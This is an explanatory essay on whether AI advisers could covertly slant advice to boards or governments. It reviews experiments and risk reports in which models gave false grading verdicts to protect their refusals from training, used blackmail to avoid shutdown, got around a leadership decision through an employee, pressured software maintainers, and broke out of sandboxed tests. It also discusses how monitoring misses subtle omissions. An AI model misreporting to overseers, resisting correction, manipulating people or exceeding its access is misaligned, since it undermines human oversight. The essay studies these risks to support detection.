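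Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve before revealing its hidden aim. They used these answers only for exploratory purposes, so the ratings are a better guide to how suspicious people were. Participants who received no warnings rated the chatbot's good intentions 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 among those who were warned. The unwarned participants rated the bias in its advice 4.3 out of 7, so some of them evidently sensed it was pushing them in one direction but still believed it meant well. Many lowered their opinion of the advice after learning the chatbot's real aim, which suggests they hadn't guessed it.

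The number of people who notice the manipulation also depends on the chatbot's design. In a small pilot study, users often recognised the first version's manipulation for themselves, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. A more capable adviser could presumably be subtler still.

Even when people had been warned, fewer than 5% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% contained no resistance at all. They disputed its claims much more often. Their trust in the chatbot's intentions fell further than their willingness to act on its advice. A board that learns its adviser is biased might likewise dispute individual findings but still use the briefing.

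The warnings depended on information that a real board wouldn't have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named its tactic and its incentive, which the interface showed to the user. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. So the experiment shows that people can resist much of an adviser's influence once they know its incentive, but the overseers of a misaligned AI might not know that.

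### What paid strangers can reveal about directors

These participants were in a different position from directors. Nearly all were deciding alone, on a subject someone else had chosen, with little or nothing to lose, and those in the quiz weren't allowed to search the web. Directors have weeks to prepare, colleagues who may disagree, other documents to read and a legal duty to take care. So the share of people who changed their minds in an experiment is a poor estimate of how many directors would.

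Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to professionals, because both groups contained the same kind of people. Participants moved further when an assistant had a secret aim than when it didn't, and much less when the screen showed them that aim. Both differences might be smaller among professionals, but they are unlikely to disappear entirely. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups, though it was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

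In one respect, the participants may have been better protected than a board would be, because Liu and colleagues told them that their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful. Directors would expect their company's chosen adviser to be on their side, especially after months of good briefings. People also tend to respond more to someone they know. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already trusts. For a board, the trusted persuader might be the chief executive or the AI itself.

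Experiments are also unlikely to show what happens when directors have a lot to lose, because researchers can't ethically let an AI persuade a company to make a disastrous decision. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions, excluded people who might be vulnerable and explained the study to participants afterwards. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a test closer to the decisions directors make, on whether a model could steer people toward bad business decisions. A better test would give experienced directors a realistic file and several days to read it, and have each of them defend their vote to the others.

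Such a test would probably show that directors do better than strangers on subjects they understand. But where the capability gap is wide, they may know little more than someone taking a quiz for a small bonus.

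## Whether current models steer people toward their own ends

The chatbots in those experiments steered people because researchers told them to. A board that consults an ordinary model hasn't given it a hidden aim, so the directors need to know whether it might slant its advice without being told to.

Researchers can keep the facts the same, change only what will happen after the model answers, and see whether the answer changes, as with the insured floods in the boardroom example.

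### Verdicts that changed with their consequences

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested this with models that grade other models' behaviour. Developers use such graders to choose training data and to decide which conversations a person should review. Each grader read a record of Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to help its operator, the organisation that had deployed it, with work involving either experiments designed to distress AI systems or the surveillance of citizens. The grader had to say whether Claude had followed the operator's instructions, and the right answer was always no, however good Claude's reasons were.

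In the standard version, the grader learned that developers would use conversations marked "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A true verdict would therefore help to train away refusals that Claude models often treat as morally important. In the reversed version, developers would discourage whatever the grader marked "compliant", so a false verdict would no longer protect the refusals. Claude Mythos Preview made 90 gradings under each set of instructions:

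| What the grader's instructions said | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| A true verdict will train away the refusals | 85.6% |
| Nothing about consequences | 27.8% |
| A false verdict will train away the refusals | 16.7% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

Mythos Preview made five times as many mistakes when a correct verdict would lead to the refusals being removed. A careless grader would have made about as many whichever verdict had that consequence. Some Claude graders also acknowledged in their written reasoning that the model had refused, then gave the opposite verdict because of how it would affect training. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but the pattern of verdicts supports it here.

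Some of the wrong verdicts had a more innocent cause. When the instructions didn't mention consequences, graders sometimes reasoned that a principled refusal counted as obeying a higher rule, such as the developer's guidelines. The stricter definition ruled out that reading, and the share of wrong verdicts fell to 6.7%. But under that definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable verdict in 75.6% of gradings. Most of the unusable responses from the Claude graders were deliberate refusals to grade.

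An explicit option to decline reduced wrong verdicts further, to 4 out of 90. Every verdict Mythos Preview gave under these instructions was wrong, but developers would also have seen dozens of refusals to grade and could have asked about them. Declining keeps a conversation out of the set of bad examples, as a false verdict does, but it does so openly. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may decline a task in this way but should not influence its own training without permission.

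The other four Claude models gave wrong verdicts in 62% to 83% of gradings in the standard version, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. Every record showed a Claude model refusing on grounds that tend to sway Claude models, and Lynch and colleagues didn't search as hard for causes that might sway the others, so the gap doesn't show that the other companies' models are more honest in general.

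The effect also appeared in a longer task, in which a model tested another model, wrote a report on it and added a verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong verdict in all ten runs of the standard version, while none of the three models given the task did so in 30 runs of the reversed version. In one of the standard runs, Opus 4.6 described the other model's refusal accurately in its report and then marked that model compliant. A reader of the full report could have spotted the contradiction, but someone who read only the verdict would have been misled.

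A grader differs from a board's adviser in that software may act on its verdicts before any person reads them. Its wrong verdicts were also false statements that anyone could catch by reading the conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a current model will sometimes mislead its overseers to protect an outcome, but little evidence about whether it can do so subtly. It also makes it more plausible that a system might prefer some outcomes to others beyond answering well, which is a premise of the argument about oracles. Here the preference probably came from values the developer had tried to teach, and many people would share it.

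### An assistant that worked through an employee

In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional version of Anthropic. It found an old test result suggesting that the company was about to publish a false claim about a model's safety. It reported this to its coworkers and then to the company's leaders, who considered the report and told it to drop the issue. After the launch, it tried to contact outside reviewers but didn't have the access to do so. It then encouraged an employee who was already half willing to act. She told researchers at other companies about the issue, and they asked Anthropic to repeat the test.

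The assistant had no way of sending its message, but it got the message out through an employee who had the access it lacked. This is a difficulty for the policy of keeping AI safe by denying it the means to act. The assistant didn't deceive the employee, since she knew what it wanted and it warned her that she could lose her job. But with her help, it got around a decision that the company's leaders had already made. A board might face the same problem if its adviser also talked to the engineers.

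An AI played the employee and everyone else in this story, so the story is weak evidence of how real employees would respond. Lynch and colleagues also deliberately searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, and adjusted the scenarios as they went. The concern was legitimate, and a model might not go so far for a worse cause.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models do this. Each step the assistant took could seem reasonable by itself, and Lynch and colleagues had no automated method that could reliably recognise the whole pattern. They instead measured how often a model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, six other models in 1 of 20 each, and another six, including Opus 4.5, in none.

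The model that had acted through an employee got a perfect score on the simpler measure. This was partly due to changes in the scenario, since the model had disclosed more in earlier versions. A company that logged only what its AI did directly would miss anything the AI got a person to do. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out much, because a model that discloses information 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of not doing so in any of them.

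Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 2025, Anthropic found that models in simulations would sometimes blackmail a user to avoid being shut down, and it later reported much better results on the same tests. But when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so the original result didn't prove that the model would never blackmail a user. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model didn't mention being tested, though it might have suspected a test without writing that down.

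### Why Anthropic rates the risk to governments as low

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. One possibility they consider is close to the plant example, with a government in place of the board. A model that influences what information reaches important officials would use that influence to push government decisions toward its own interests. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, calls this "decision sabotage". Anthropic believes that, leaving aside use by leading AI developers, use by governments accounts for a large majority of the risk.

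Anthropic relies mainly on its view that Opus 4.6 does not consistently aim to steer people toward its own ends. It argues that to change important government decisions, a model would have to make strategic choices about what to show many officials and advisers, over many interactions, without arousing suspicion. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances couldn't keep this up.

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 has no consistent aim of its own. People used its earlier models widely without seeing warning signs. Its tests of Opus 4.6 found no such aim, and it considers it very unlikely that the model could hide one from those tests. Researchers have also trained models to lie about certain subjects, and those models usually admitted it when pressed.

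Anthropic counts governments' caution as a second, weaker protection. Governments adopt new technology slowly, and AI models don't yet have a reputation for being highly reliable. Anthropic considers monitoring the weakest protection, because it sees much less of what its models do in other organisations. It still thinks officials would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations.

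The main argument protects a government better than it protects the board in the plant example. Changing a country's policy might take hundreds of slanted briefings, but the board votes once, after reading two pages. A model with no consistent aim could still tilt that one briefing if something about the plant happened to trigger it, much as the surveillance cases did for the graders. (Anthropic was assessing catastrophic risks, so it had no reason to consider a single chemical plant.)

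Even for a government, a model's need to make many attempts is a safeguard only if officials can recognise them. Suppose a model needs 200 slanted briefings to change a policy. If each has a 1% chance of looking suspicious enough for someone to investigate, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the chance per briefing is 0.1%, the chance that at least one will falls to 18%. For omissions like the missing floods, the chance per briefing could easily be closer to 0.1%.

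Anthropic also has little evidence about how models behave when governments use them. It expected them to behave no differently there, but based this on "a few very lightweight assessments". It said that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder, and that it therefore couldn't be confident of catching a hidden trigger that an adversary had planted in the model. It also notes that small amounts of extra training can significantly change how a model behaves, so results for one version may not apply to another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, therefore assesses Claude Gov, a version for government customers, separately.

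Slow adoption may not remain a protection, because models could gain a reputation for reliability and, as Alexander argued, individuals can use them before their institutions do.

### The August 2026 report and its reviewers

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) included the government scenario in the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and judged the overall risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally, still includes the scenario. By then Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating covers eight kinds of sabotage together, so it isn't a separate estimate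 of the risk to government decisions.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains the newer argument. Anthropic expects less risk from outside organisations than from its own use because outsiders use its models less, and more conservatively. The argument's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine human oversight. If so, serious misalignment would probably have left visible signs, so the absence of such signs is reassuring.

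Steering through advice may need less concealment than most other kinds of sabotage. A model that copies itself to an outside computer has to hide a series of suspicious actions, while a model that leaves out the floods only has to make its briefing look normal. It would still have to keep its motive out of any written reasoning that people might read. The Claude graders often failed to do this, which supports Anthropic's claim about current models. Their failure is less reassuring if the organisation receiving the advice never reads the reasoning.

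METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. In its review of the first, METR (2025) covered the government scenario and agreed with the overall conclusion. It had more access for that review than for any of its earlier evaluations. Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

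In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes that review as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low. This is useful support, but reviewers who see only a company's written argument can check its reasoning better than its facts.

Mowshowitz had already criticised the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He agreed that current models probably lack strong covert capabilities, but pointed out that most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with those capabilities might recognise. He also objected to treating misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as much less dangerous, since those could be the contexts where the model has a lot to gain or is confident that nobody is testing it. An adviser that gave honest briefings until the plant came up would fit his description.

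A bias that starts in a few conversations might also spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this danger will grow as developers give models lasting memory and access to more of an organisation's information. For example, an AI might note in a shared file that flood surveys aren't worth mentioning, and every later briefing might then leave them out. The bias would then have the consistency that, according to Anthropic's argument, it lacks. Redwood found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only place where a company had explicitly discussed this risk for a particular model.

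### Tilts and pressure that people noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

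This was sycophancy rather than steering, but the episode shows that a company can release a model with a strong bias that its tests failed to catch. People noticed quickly because the flattery was crude and appeared in all kinds of conversations. A bias that affected only advice about riverside factories would appear in very few conversations, and no user would see enough of them to recognise a pattern.

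Other cases involved open pressure on people. According to Lynch and colleagues, after the maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to comply.

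Both agents could act in ways that a purely advisory AI can't, such as publishing an article. But the maintainers, like directors, had the authority to decide, so the agents had to influence a person to get past it. The institute's case is encouraging because requiring a person's decision worked as a safeguard. However, the maintainer could tell that someone was pressing him and could say no, whereas a director whose briefing leaves out the floods faces no obvious pressure and has nothing to refuse.

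Developers also report tests for manipulation in their system cards and risk assessments. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.6 more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants in some test environments when its instructions told it to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. This suggests caution about telling an adviser to get a project approved by any means, because the model may then treat the directors as obstacles. The finding doesn't show that the model would manipulate the person it was advising, or that it would manipulate anyone without such instructions.

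Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with earlier models, so older problems may remain. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company warned potential investors in October that some models had shown behaviour resembling manipulation, including blackmail.

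### How many tilts go unnoticed

Nearly all these cases were found because the behaviour was conspicuous or because researchers had built a test to reveal it. We can't use them to estimate how often models tilt advice without knowing what share of tilted advice people catch. If people noticed five tilted briefings, the total was probably about ten if they usually catch half, but about 500 if they usually catch 1%.

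Uncertainty also remains when nobody finds any steering, and how much depends on how likely monitoring was to detect it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model consistently tilts its advice to officials. If monitoring would reveal this 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If monitoring would reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. Anthropic considers monitoring in governments weak, so its low rating for risks to governments depends heavily on its other evidence about the model's aims.

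Even conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company found the break-ins only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI, and asked whether it would notice other misconduct.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then reported that the first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed some relevant ones. These contained a fourth break-in, which happened in January but wasn't found until August. In response, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The company found no other incidents as serious as those four.

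A search like this works because a break-in leaves traces that software can look for, but a missing sentence about floods leaves no such trace. Using Claude as the reviewer could also be a problem if it shared the aim behind the omission. Lynch and colleagues warn of this after seeing graders excuse refusals that the graders approved of. Anthropic has acknowledged part of this difficulty, saying in its October filing with the US financial regulator that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*).

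A company could measure how often its reviewers catch slanted briefings by slanting some on purpose. It might take 100 honest briefings, remove an important finding from 20 of them, and count how many of those omissions its reviewers catch. If they caught only two, a year without any detected omissions would be very weak evidence that there were none. If they caught 18, it would be much stronger evidence, but only for the kinds of omission the company had thought to test.
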